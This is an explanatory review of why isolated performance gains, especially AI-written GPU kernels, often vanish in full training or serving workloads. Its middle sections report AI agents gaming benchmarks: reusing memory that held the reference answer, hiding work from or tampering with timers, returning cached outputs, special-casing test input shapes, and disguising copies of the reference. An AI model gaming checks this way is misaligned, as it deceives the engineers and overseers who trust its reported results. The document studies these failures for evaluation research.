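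Jain and colleagues therefore added prefetch instructions to the software for these operations. They also wrote a controller that switches off the hardware prefetchers only when memory traffic stays above 80% of its limit, and switches them on again when traffic stays below 60%. With both changes, throughput rose by about 10% on busy machines. They measured this gain by comparing performance before and after a rollout that took several weeks, so other changes during that time may have affected the result. They had chosen the controller's thresholds using a stronger design, with two groups of 10,000 machines each over two weeks.

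Switching off the prefetchers did harm by itself, so a loop that scored each change separately would have discarded it before anyone added the software instructions.

Jain and colleagues still used microbenchmarks to narrow down the options. For the routine that copies memory, they tried many settings for how far ahead to fetch and how much to fetch at once. They then ran the best settings in load tests, and if either kind of test showed no improvement, they tried different settings. A good microbenchmark result alone was not enough to get a change into production.

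### Databases and machine learning systems

The gain from a change in one system can be a poor guide to its gain in another. Hunter and colleagues also tested their allocator on Redis, an open-source database, with 2,000 trials of a million requests each in every configuration. Redis gained between 0.4% and 0.8%, compared with 6.3% for Google's Spanner database and 26% for TensorFlow. TensorFlow had more to gain because its old settings returned unused memory to the operating system at a high rate, which saved memory but broke up the huge pages.

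In database research, the local improvement is often a more accurate estimate of how much data a query will produce at each step. A database can usually answer a query in many ways. For example, if the query combines five tables, the database must choose which two to combine first. A component called the query optimizer estimates how many rows each step will produce and uses those estimates to choose a plan. Researchers can measure the accuracy of the estimates without running the query, so accuracy is a convenient proxy for speed.

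Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, in *How good are query optimizers, really?* (2015), tested how much a database's estimates matter. They built the Join Order Benchmark from a complex real-world data set and realistic queries that combine many tables. Every estimator they tested, including industrial-quality ones, routinely produced large errors. They found that the database needs estimates to choose a good order for combining tables, but performs poorly if it relies on them too heavily.

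Better estimates can therefore be valuable, but they make a query faster only if they lead the optimizer to choose a faster plan. If one estimator is wrong by a factor of 1,000 and another by a factor of 10, but both lead to the same plan, the more accurate one saves no time. When two plans look almost equally good, a small correction to an estimate might save most of the running time. Amdahl's law can't predict the result in either case, because it deals only with the time a component takes, not with the quality of the optimizer's decisions.

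In *Still Asking*, a retrospective ten years later, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) credit the benchmark with reviving research on row estimates, including methods that use machine learning. They still list robustness and realistic workloads among the open problems.

### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

Local gains do vanish in full systems, for various reasons. But the published cases can't show what percentage vanish, because people write about optimizations that failed in an interesting way or succeeded in a surprising one. The V8 team listed the worst examples from its work on Octane but didn't say how many other optimizations had helped both the benchmark and real pages. SPEC flagged thousands of results, but all of them involved one optimization in one compiler.

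The cases also come from a small group of people. V8 is a Google project, and Chris Kennelly is an author of both benchmarking guides, the allocator paper and *Limoncello*. Google's programs are unusually large and share heavily loaded machines, so a change is more likely to have side effects on caches and memory traffic. A small program running alone on a laptop may have fewer of these problems.

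The compiler studies come closest to a count because they report every program they tested. In *STABILIZER*, -O3 significantly sped up six of 18 programs and slowed three. But those results cover only one set of optimizations. To estimate how often local gains vanish, researchers would need to choose many optimizations before anyone knew their results, then measure each one both locally and end to end. Google's experiments on 1% of its machines could produce such data, but the published accounts cover only selected changes. Kennelly and Evlogimenos offer the nearest thing to an estimate. In their judgment, if a passing test of a small piece of code gives engineers medium confidence that the code will work correctly in production, a good microbenchmark should give them relatively low confidence that the speedup will appear there.

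The size of a gain helps indicate which explanations are plausible. Mytkowicz and colleagues accept that memory layout is unlikely to explain a severalfold speedup, though it can easily produce or hide one of 10%. A very large speedup can still come from a faulty test, as in Kennelly's benchmark that took no time.

Nobody has a figure for how often human engineers' local gains disappear in a full workload, which makes it hard to judge AI agents fairly. If half of an agent's local gains disappear there, that is a good reason to test them in a full workload, but it doesn't show that the agent is worse than a human engineer.

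## How do AI agents report speedups that are not real?

AI agents report four kinds of false speedup, which look different from one another in a full workload. The measurement may be wrong, or the code may skip the work. The code may be fast or correct only on the tested inputs. Or the code may really run faster but make something else worse that the test doesn't measure.

Much of the evidence comes from *KernelBench* (2025), a set of 250 tasks in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. A model receives PyTorch code and must write a faster kernel for it. A test program compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's and times both. One hundred tasks contain a single operation, another hundred chain several together, and fifty are whole model architectures. In early 2025, models produced a kernel that was correct and faster than PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average.

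### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Nvidia-backed startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for GPUs. According to Import AI (2025), the models included DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1. Sakana AI reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's.

Users on X soon found that Sakana's kernels made training slower, and one measured a 3× slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in Sakana's code. In a February 22 statement, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana thanked a reader for testing its kernels and acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of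 cases.

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit involving memory that still held the reference answer. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug of this kind in KernelBench. The test program ran PyTorch's version first and the new kernel immediately afterwards, so the new kernel could receive the same block of memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the output would then pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first.

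### The measurement is wrong

A program gives a GPU work by putting it in a queue, called a stream, and then continues without waiting for the result. To time a kernel correctly, the test program has to wait until the GPU has finished. If the kernel puts its work in a stream that the timer doesn't track, the timer stops early and records little more than the time it takes to start the work. The calculation may still finish before the test program checks the output, in which case the output is correct.

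*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 submissions that hid work this way and another 134 that tampered with the timing functions to make them report low times. The benchmark, from Nvidia, has 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models.

In one case, a kernel recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later, but the calculation went to a different queue and was left out of the recording. The calculation ran once during recording, which filled the output with correct results, and the timed replays then did nothing. Lin and colleagues classify this as an exploit, although a human programmer could make the same mistake.

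*RealisticTritonBench* (2026), which tests kernels inside real AI frameworks, explains why these speedups should disappear in a full workload. Hidden work either adds to the total time or finishes too late for the next operation, which then reads the wrong data. The benchmark also runs its timer and accuracy test in separate processes, where the kernel can't alter them. The empty recording would fail the accuracy test because it would return old results for new inputs.

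A measurement can also mislead when nobody has exploited it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that dozens of the original tasks took only microseconds on a fast GPU. The fixed time needed to start a kernel could dominate the measured time and hide the difference between a good kernel and a poor one. The lab made the tasks larger, and one task's runtime rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

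### The work is not done

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, list six ways in which generated code avoided the task of writing a useful kernel:

- It called the reference code directly.
- It called the reference code and passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it.
- It ran custom kernels that added zero or multiplied by one.
- It ran a custom kernel and ignored the output.
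- It put the custom kernel in a branch that the program never took.
- It defined a custom kernel and never called it.

They don't report how often each one occurred.

Most of this code runs at about the speed of the reference, so it wouldn't show a large speedup, but it can still earn a reward. Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 with a formula that gives a correct kernel about half the maximum reward for only matching the speed of PyTorch's compiler. Baronio and colleagues scored each correct kernel as 0.3 plus its speedup, so copying the reference would earn 1.3, while a correct original kernel at half the reference's speed would earn 0.8. Baronio's team saw frequent copying when they trained a small model that struggled to write correct kernels. The copies were probably the only answers that earned anything, so training reinforced them. Both teams added checks that gave such answers no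 reward.

A disguised copy of the reference showed no speedup in the isolated test and would show none in a full workload. There is no local gain to check in the full system, so someone has to inspect the code to find the problem.

Reused outputs are different because they can produce enormous local gains. Lin and colleagues found 67 submissions that calculated the answer during the correctness check, stored it, and returned the stored copy while the timer ran. In a full workload the inputs keep changing, so the stored answer soon becomes wrong and the model's accuracy falls. (Storing results is a legitimate optimization when real inputs repeat, and the code checks that they match. That gain would survive.)

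Sometimes a benchmark task can be solved without any computation. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is always zero. A kernel that simply returned zeros could be correct for every input and get a measured speedup of 30× to 200×. The researchers removed the three tasks because the fault was in the benchmark.

### The code fits only the tested inputs

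The largest speedup that Zhang and colleagues observed was 374×, on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. KernelBench tested it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always identical to the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned the input untouched if its dimensions exactly matched those used in the test, and ran a ReLU kernel otherwise.

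Zhang and colleagues caught this by repeating the test with every number negated. They consider the shortcut deliberate, because the condition matched the test exactly and the code included a working alternative. Regardless of intent, a kernel fails their hidden tests if its output is wrong on any of four sets of inputs: the original numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1.

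A full workload could expose the ReLU code in two ways. If the model uses the same dimensions as the test, the code will leave negative numbers unchanged and the results will be wrong. If the model uses other dimensions, the genuine kernel will run and produce correct results, but without the 374× speedup. An engineer therefore has to check both accuracy and speed.

Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions fixed because tuning code for particular dimensions is normal in GPU programming, and they did not want to penalize it. Their standard is narrower than Gallego's, whose held-out configurations could change the input size as well as the data.

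### The speed has a hidden cost

Storing numbers with fewer digits takes less memory and lets a GPU calculate faster. Lin and colleagues flagged 259 submissions for calculating at a lower precision than the problem specified and then converting the result back. They consider this a legitimate optimization rather than a hack if the problem doesn't need full precision and the output stays within a tight margin of error.

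Passing the official test doesn't show whether a speedup is real. Qu and colleagues, at Amazon, ran a large search on SOL-ExecBench with Claude Opus 5.5. On one problem, an early kernel that used low-precision arithmetic ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and was correct on all the official inputs. It failed on some additional input sizes because its rounding errors grew as it added up longer lists of numbers. A more precise version passed at 4.17×, and the search eventually reached 15.20×. On another problem, a kernel produced numbers too large for its 16-bit format when the inputs were extreme. Replacing it cut the speedup from 1.62× to about 0.48×, which is slower than the baseline.

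A kernel can also lose precision when the agent isn't trying to game the test. GPT-5.5 wrote one KernelBench kernel using a variance formula that needs fewer passes over the data but loses precision by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a well-known pitfall in numerical programming.

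Lower precision should keep most of its speedup in a full workload because the GPU has less work to do. An engineer who measured only the running time would accept the change. The harm appears in the accuracy of the model's output, and only if the workload is sensitive enough to the error.

Shetty and Jain (2025) found that agents optimizing real software sometimes deleted features. This can save time in the full program too, and testers will notice only if their workload uses the missing feature. Other optimizations use more memory. This isn't a hack, but a kernel that is fast alone may run out of memory when it shares the GPU with the rest of a large model. GPT-5.5 increased peak memory use in 28% of its correct KernelBench kernels.

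### Hacking and weak effort

Some disappointing results fit none of these classes. Baronio and colleagues trained their model, Kevin, on tasks that combine a slow operation, such as a convolution, with fast ones, such as ReLU. Fusing them into one kernel is often a good solution because it avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. The model sometimes fused only the fast operations and left the convolution to PyTorch.

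Baronio and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is closer to weak effort, because the output is correct, the timer is accurate and any small gain is real. The gain should survive in a full workload, but it will be small because it comes from operations that take up little of the running time. The model did ignore an instruction to replace PyTorch's operations, which matters if the goal is to teach a model to write kernels, but much less if it is to make a program faster.

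Baronio and colleagues responded by giving no reward to any answer that used PyTorch operations. Such a strict rule can exclude well-engineered answers, since library code is often hard to beat. In Qu and colleagues' search, a reviewer rejected a kernel that fell back on a library, although it had passed every automatic check. Partly as a result, their final kernel for that problem ran at 0.30 times the speed of the baseline.

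They also banned kernels that timed several versions of themselves on first use and kept the fastest. They classify this as a reward hack, but programmers often tune software this way. Removing the tuning from one kernel cut its speedup from 25.36× to 23.88×, a loss of 6%. A long-running service would probably have kept most of the gain from tuning, because it would run the tuning only once.

### How often agents do it

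Lin and colleagues flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of everything their agents submitted, which implies a total of about 4,100. They don't name the model behind the agents. The four most common exploits were:

| What the code did | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Likely result in a full workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated at lower precision | 259 | 6.4% | Faster, but possibly less accurate |
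| Tampered with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | No gain from the tampering |
| Hid work from the timer | 100 | 2.5% | No gain, or wrong output |
| Returned stored results | 67 | 1.6% | Wrong output |

Lower precision is the most common exploit, accounting for 44% of the flagged submissions, and it is also the one that a timing test in a full workload is most likely to miss.

The 14.5% is a share of submissions, not of problems or finished kernels. Agents submitted many versions for each problem, and Lin and colleagues discarded the flagged ones. They define reward hacking as an attempt to game the test, but they identify it from the code and its behavior, without separate evidence of intent. The count excludes any hacks their checks missed.

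Shetty and Jain studied GSO, a benchmark in which models optimize real codebases. A solution succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain used GPT-5 to judge whether each solution was a genuine improvement. On average, 30% of the solutions from recent frontier models were hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. OpenAI's o3 passed with hacks on up to 30% of tasks.

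Both averages use all tasks as the denominator, so the tests caught about two-fifths of the hacks. For the same reason, hacks made up more than 18% of passing solutions, unless every solution passed. GSO's speed requirement then removed many of the remaining hacks, and the hack rate fell as Shetty and Jain raised the threshold. A higher threshold wouldn't have helped with the ReLU kernel, which had the highest speedup of all.

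*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that OpenAI's o3 also stood out in tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, because it often exploited the test environment instead of doing the intended work. The replication focused on the task its author considered most hackable, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model.

Hacked submissions are less common in public competitions, where people and agents both submit code. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues counted 4,889 hacked submissions out of 141,800 (3.45%) in three kernel competitions. After they installed a new system to block hacks, the count was 152 out of 40,998 (0.37%). Changes in who took part or what they submitted may also have contributed to the drop.

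These percentages can't be ranked against one another because the studies used different tasks, rules and detectors, and the competition figures include code that people wrote.

### The revised KernelBench score

Stricter testing can turn an apparent speedup into a slowdown. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on KernelBench. They gave each model five independent attempts at each task, with no chance to revise its code, and kept the fastest correct kernel. GPT-5.5's kernels had an average speedup of 1.43× under the standard rules. Under stricter rules, the average fell to 0.88×, which was slower than PyTorch but still the best of the seven.

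Most of the drop came from a fairer baseline rather than from removing hacks. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication, which PyTorch can use for ordinary 32-bit numbers if the programmer changes one setting. This makes the arithmetic much faster but slightly less precise. KernelBench timed PyTorch with the setting off, so a kernel that used the special units could appear to be a large improvement. Zhang and colleagues turned the setting on for their PyTorch baseline.

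On tasks that chain several operations, the new baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden correctness tests reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85×. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they reduced the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the new baseline took it to 0.90×. Some of the kernels that failed the hidden tests had ordinary numerical errors, like the variance formula, so even this part of the drop isn't all due to hacking.

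Whether a full workload runs faster would depend on the same setting. If the program had it off, a kernel that used the special units could speed it up, although the programmer could get much of that gain by changing one line. The gain would disappear if the setting was already on.

The revised scores also don't show that models can't write fast kernels. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses the special units by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on the chained operations. Agents that can test and revise their code do much better. By November 2026, Qu and colleagues' kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's optimized baseline across 209 SOL-ExecBench problems. Nvidia's system timed the kernels and marked them correct. The search had also found reward hacks, which Qu and colleagues say they caught before submitting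 anything.

Those speedups are still for isolated kernels. Qu and colleagues plan to install the kernels in a serving engine and measure how much faster it responds. They expect a smaller gain there because serving engines already use well-tuned kernels.

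## What happens when agents' code is run inside a full workload?

When researchers install agents' kernels in a full workload, most of the speedups measured in isolation disappear. In one experiment on model training, about three quarters of the attempts produced a kernel that was faster on its own but didn't make training faster. In serving engines, many of the agents' kernels crashed the model or corrupted its output. Google and Meta nevertheless report large production gains from code that their AI systems wrote.

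### Kernels in model training

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had agents optimize 43 KernelBench kernels, then used those kernels in model training. They presented the experiment at an ICLR 2026 workshop as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* and later included it as an appendix to the SpecBench paper.

The tasks cover activation functions such as ReLU, layers that normalize the numbers passing through a model, and attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another. Each task started from working PyTorch code. At each of a run's 100 steps, a model proposed edits, a test program timed the new kernel alone, and a tree search chose which version to edit next. The search could return to an earlier version and branch off in a different direction. The agent saw the isolated speedup as it worked, but not the hidden score, which was how fast a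 complete model trained with the kernel installed.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each ran the plain search and four variants that asked the agent to criticize its own work, with three trials per task. That makes 1,935 kernel runs if all of them finished.

A run counted as reward hacking, whether or not the agent intended it, if the isolated speedup was above 1.0× and the training speedup was 1.0× or less, or if the kernel failed in training.

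Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents ten problems from ALE-Bench, a benchmark of programming contest problems such as scheduling and packing. The visible score came from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set. This half of the study tests performance on held-out inputs, because the same complete program runs both times and only the data changes.

By this rule, 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking. Both figures pool all five variants of the search. In the plain search, the rates were 78.5% for kernels and 44.1% for ALE-Bench. The results by model for the plain search were:

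| Model | Kernels: hacking rate | Kernels: average gap | ALE-Bench: hacking rate | ALE-Bench: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8% | 0.765 | 43.3% ± 19.3% | 2.239 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1% | 0.959 | 55.7% ± 5.8% | 1.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1% | 0.696 | 33.3% ± 13.1% | 0.827 |

The gap is the relative improvement in the visible score minus the relative improvement in the hidden one. A kernel that ran twice as fast in isolation but didn't speed up training would have a gap of 1. On kernels, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often but had the largest average gap, while Claude Opus 4.5 hacked most often and had the smallest. The hacking rate is more useful than the average gap, because even a legitimate speedup produces a positive gap unless the kernel takes up all of the training time. The ALE-Bench results cover only ten problems, so the differences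 between models are too uncertain to rank them.

The kernel result is worse than it may sound, because the rate is a share of all runs, including any in which the agent found no speedup. If 78.5% of the plain runs were flagged, at most 21.5% produced a kernel that was faster both alone and in training. So at least 78.5% of the kernels that were faster alone failed the check.

Zhao and colleagues mention other edits besides disabling gradients that can cause this, such as writing code for a narrow set of input shapes or changing a setting that controls numerical precision for the whole program. But they don't report how many flagged kernels crashed, how many slowed training and how many made no difference. A kernel that crashes because it is incompatible with the training code counts the same as one that skips its work, so the 73.8% measures how often kernels fail in the full workload, not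 how often agents cheat.

### More steps, wider gap

The gap between the two scores grew as the search went on. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of kernel tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. They think the early steps find most of the legitimate gains, and later steps increasingly find ways to exploit the test.

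This is plausible, but some of the growth would happen even if the failure rate stayed the same. A kernel can't count as a hack until it has a visible speedup, and a longer search gives more kernels time to reach one. If 80% of visible speedups failed in training at every stage, the difference would still grow from 24 points when 30% of tasks had a visible speedup to 72 points when 90% did. The paper gives the difference between the two shares but not the shares themselves, so readers can't tell how much of the growth came from a worsening failure rate.

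The paper doesn't explain why the 57.8 points at step 100 are also well below the overall hacking rate of 73.8%. The two measures could differ if some kernels sped up training but weren't faster when run alone. Because the threshold is exactly 1.0×, measurement noise could produce a few such cases.

Extra search was not worthwhile in this setup. Ten times as many steps produced many more speedups in isolation, but most of them were useless for training.

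### The 38-pair test

The same four researchers and a colleague ran a second kernel test later in 2026. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), they compared four versions of AIDE, a research agent from their company, Weco AI. The first was a simplified version that the researchers had prepared as a starting point. An automated process produced the second and third by repeatedly rewriting the first version's code. Engineers had developed the fourth over two years.

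All four agents used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write the kernels. They differed in the code around the model, which controls what goes into each prompt, what the agent keeps in memory and which version it edits next. Each agent had 20 steps to make a kernel run faster in isolation on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

The researchers then put the kernels into the training loops of three kinds of model: GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model; ViT, which applies a similar design to images; and a CNN, an older type of image model. They tested 38 combinations of kernel and training loop and averaged the speedups over three runs. They counted a combination as reward hacking if the kernel crashed in training, or if its isolated speedup was above 1.02× and less than half of that speedup survived in training.

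The simplified starting agent had a hacking rate of 55% (21 of 38 pairs). The rate was 39% (15 pairs) for the earlier of the two rewritten versions and 32% (12 pairs) for the later one. The human-built agent's rate was also 39% (15 pairs).

The model never changed, so the surrounding code seems to have a large effect on how often isolated speedups fail. Srikanth and colleagues couldn't identify which of the rewrites was responsible. The drop from 21 to 12 is more convincing than the latest agent's lead over the human-built one, which was only three pairs and could easily be luck. The pairs also may not be independent, because one kernel can go into more than one training loop.

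The rate can also fall because an agent finds fewer speedups in isolation. An agent that finds none has none to lose in training, so it would score 0%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 38 kernels passed 1.02× in isolation for each agent, so it isn't clear whether the later agents found more speedups that lasted or just fewer speedups. The later agents did get better at optimizing other kinds of code, which makes it less likely that they just found fewer speedups.

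The two studies' rates, 78.5% and 32%, don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that the problem shrank by more than half. The newer rule excludes isolated speedups of 2% or less, which could be noise. But it can flag a kernel that does make training faster if less than half of the isolated speedup survives, a standard that is hard to meet for a kernel that takes up little of the training time. The models and the number of steps also differed.

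### Swapping one kernel in a serving engine

Full workloads include training a model and serving a trained model to users. In serving, the kernels have to work inside an engine that someone else wrote.

*FlashInfer-Bench* can swap kernels without editing the engine. It works with FlashInfer, a library of kernels that popular engines already use. Before the engine starts, *FlashInfer-Bench* uses past test results to discard kernels whose errors are too large and to record the fastest remaining kernel for each input shape. When the engine calls an operation, *FlashInfer-Bench* looks up the input shape and runs the recorded kernel. With swapping turned off, the engine runs its original code. Each lookup takes one or two microseconds, and the total overhead was below 0.8% of the time per request.

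The end-to-end test used a single operation, a normalization step in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, running in the open-source engine SGLang. These are the results for batches of 64 requests:

| Kernel | Time per call, alone | Time per request, in the engine |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer's own | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| Written by GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

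The kernels' ranking carries over to the whole system, but the relative size of their slowdowns doesn't, although the paper concludes that a kernel's efficiency carries over directly. Compared with the original kernel, GPT-5's added 2.8 times as much time per call as Gemini's. In the engine, it added 121 milliseconds against Gemini's 5, or 24 times as much. If every request makes the same number of calls, the two ratios should be about equal. Noise might explain the mismatch, since each figure is an average of only four requests.

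The paper also describes the Gemini kernel as faster than the original, but it was slower with batches of 64. At that batch size, the experiment shows two local slowdowns that persisted in the full system. It includes no example of an agent's local gain doing so.

### Swapping many kernels at once

Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *FastKernels*. They reported speedups of 1.6× to 6.6× in isolation and at most 1.25× in the full system, the figures that Lee and colleagues cited in *A2Optimizer*.

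The researchers built their benchmark from 47 real model architectures. They tested the agents on 11 of them, including language models, image generators, an object detector and a model that predicts protein shapes. To create the test cases, they ran each model on real requests and recorded the shape of the data in every call. They reduced the 12.4 million calls to 582 test cases. The agents had to beat the kernels that production software already uses, which is harder than beating plain PyTorch code.

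Each task copies the interface of the corresponding module (a self-contained part of a model, such as a layer) in the production software. An agent's version takes the same inputs and returns the same outputs, so engineers can put it in the original's place. Oliaro and colleagues then ran the complete model on real requests, with everything a production system uses to group requests and divide work among GPUs.

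Two correct runs of the same model can produce slightly different outputs, so the researchers ran the production version twice and measured the difference. An agent's version got full marks for accuracy if its output differed by roughly that much or less, and it lost marks as the difference grew.

Five agents took part, working a total of 6,900 hours. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are general coding agents. KDA and AKO are built on top of such agents for kernel work, and versions of both had done well in a kernel-writing contest. Dr. Kernel is a smaller model trained to write kernels.

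Some problems appeared before the kernels reached a full model. Large modules call smaller ones, and in the isolated tests those smaller ones were the production versions. When the researchers switched on all of an agent's best kernels, 26 of the 71 winning layers gave incorrect results. For Codex, 13 of 18 did. Others kept working but lost speed. Claude Code had made the main part of an object detector 30.3 times as fast, but this fell to 7.2 times when that part used Claude Code's own smaller kernels.

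Writing the smaller kernels first and then building the layers on top of them partly fixed this problem. The agents produced 80 correct winning layers this way, instead of 45.

The full models were a harder test. Oliaro and colleagues installed two sets of kernels from each agent in each of the 11 models, which makes 110 attempts. Only 22 ran correctly without changes. When a model crashed or produced garbage, the researchers removed the kernel responsible and tried again until the model worked. The table shows the results for the kernels that the agents wrote independently of one another:

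| Agent | Speedup of whole layers, alone | Models that worked unchanged | Models that worked after removing bad kernels | Speedup of those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.48× | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15× |
| Claude Code | 4.74× | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09× |
| KDA | 3.05× | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13× |
| Codex | 2.92× | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96× |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97× | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0.98× |

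(The 1.25× comes from AKO's other set, in which it built the layers on top of its finished smaller kernels.)

Speed in isolated tests was a poor guide to which agent was most useful. Claude Code's kernels matched or beat KDA's at every level of those tests, but KDA's worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's worked in six. On the benchmark's overall score, which multiplies speed by accuracy and by the range of models that work, KDA got 1.11 and Claude Code got 0.35. KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds planning and review stages. Even Dr. Kernel, whose kernels were no faster than the production ones on average, scored higher than Claude Code. It had produced far fewer kernels worth installing, so fewer could cause failures.

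Most of the failures look like ordinary engineering problems. Of the removed kernels whose fault the researchers could identify, 86% failed for one of two reasons. Some conflicted with the compiler that production systems use to speed up a whole model, for example by calling outside code that the compiler couldn't follow. Others crashed on input shapes that never came up in the isolated tests. A few kernels passed every isolated check but still ruined the output, and in one case an image generator produced textures instead of pictures.

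Oliaro and colleagues had already screened the kernels for reward hacking in the isolated tests, and they don't describe these failures as hacks. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, however, any kernel that is faster alone but fails in the full workload counts as a hack. If crashes were similarly common in Zhao and colleagues' training runs, much of the 73.8% could be incompatible code.

The models that did work gained little, partly because the removed kernels contributed nothing and some of the others slowed down when they ran together. The rest could save no more than their share of the running time, and the gains were largest in models where the rewritten kernels took up most of it. The object detector ran up to 2.2 times as fast, and the protein model 1.7 times. Language models in serving engines stayed within 6% of their original speed, probably because engineers have already spent years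 tuning those kernels.

All of these measurements come from Nvidia's B200 GPU, and a kernel that helps there may not help on other GPUs. Still, the benchmark reflects practical use better than the training experiments do, because the agents had hours to work on each kernel and faced strong competition.

### Gains in Google's data centers

The results above come from benchmarks, where researchers choose the tasks in advance and report the failures. Companies that use agents in production report mainly their successes, but they measure them on real traffic.

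*ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google that makes small efficiency fixes in ordinary C++ code. The system starts from a catalog of known inefficiencies, which the team assembled from decades of past code changes. A typical one is failing to reserve enough memory for a growing list at the start, so that the program has to move the list to a larger block of memory each time the list outgrows its current one. Another is copying data that the program only needs to read.

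ECO looks for these patterns in code that uses a lot of computing resources. A profiler continuously samples the programs in Google's data centers, and ECO uses the samples to pick functions, generally ones that account for 0.1% to 25% of a program's processor time. It then searches those functions for code that resembles a known inefficiency, and a language model writes the fix.

Each fix must pass automated tests, a review by the model itself and a review by the engineers who own the code. After the fix goes live, the profiler tracks how many programs have adopted it and whether their resource use changes at the same time. If performance gets worse, engineers can undo the change.

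Google has put more than 6,400 of these fixes into production. They changed over 25,000 lines, or about four lines each, and engineers had to undo fewer than 0.5% of them. The team estimates that the fixes save the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores in total, or very roughly 50 per fix.

The fixes weren't impressive in isolation. Lin, Maas and colleagues wrote three microbenchmarks and had an older Gemini model optimize them using four prompt styles. The median speedups ranged from 0.99× to 1.22×, while a human expert achieved 3.59×, 1.22× and 1.82× on the three benchmarks. But a gain of a few percent matters a lot in a function that thousands of machines run all day, whereas in the Turborepo case a huge local gain hardly mattered.

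ECO also puts little pressure on its model to game a benchmark, because it applies fixes that have worked before rather than timing hundreds of versions and keeping the fastest. This may matter as much as the production measurements, though the paper doesn't test the two separately.

The low rate of reversals shows that the fixes rarely did noticeable harm, but not that each one helped, because a fix with no effect would normally stay in place. The total is also based on matching the spread of each fix to changes in resource use, which is weaker evidence than the randomized experiment Google ran on its memory allocator. Chris Kennelly is an author of this paper too, so it isn't independent of Google's earlier performance research.

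### Gains in Meta's advertising models

Meta's system resembles the search loops in the benchmarks more closely. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that tries hundreds of versions of a kernel and scores each one by its speedup over compiled PyTorch code. A version that gives wrong results scores zero. Because the kernels are scored in isolation, an agent could in principle exploit the score in all the ways that agents exploited KernelBench.

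Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports speedups between 1.25× and 17× for individual operations. The company's blog post on the system gives two results for whole models. On Nvidia GPUs, the advertising model Andromeda handled over 60% more requests than a version that already used optimized kernels from Nvidia's libraries and PyTorch's compiler. Another advertising model trained over 25% faster on MTIA, a chip that Meta designs for itself.

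These gains are much larger than the end-to-end gains for language models in *FastKernels*. Handling 60% more requests means spending 37.5% less time on each, if the GPU does nothing else. By Amdahl's law, the rewritten kernels must have taken at least 37.5% of the original time. That is believable because Meta's advertising models use many unusual operations that no standard library covers, so the original code was probably less well tuned than the kernels in a popular serving engine.

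Meta doesn't explain how it measured either gain or how much the other models improved. It has well over a thousand ranking models and presumably picked two of the best results. The post also reports a perfect score on KernelBench, with all 250 kernels correct and faster than PyTorch. That score adds little because the correct output for some of the benchmark's tasks was zero for every input.

Google's and Meta's results show that agents' local gains can survive in production and sometimes add up to a lot. But neither company reports how many promising changes it rejected because they didn't help in production, so their results can't be compared with the 73.8% to find a typical rate.

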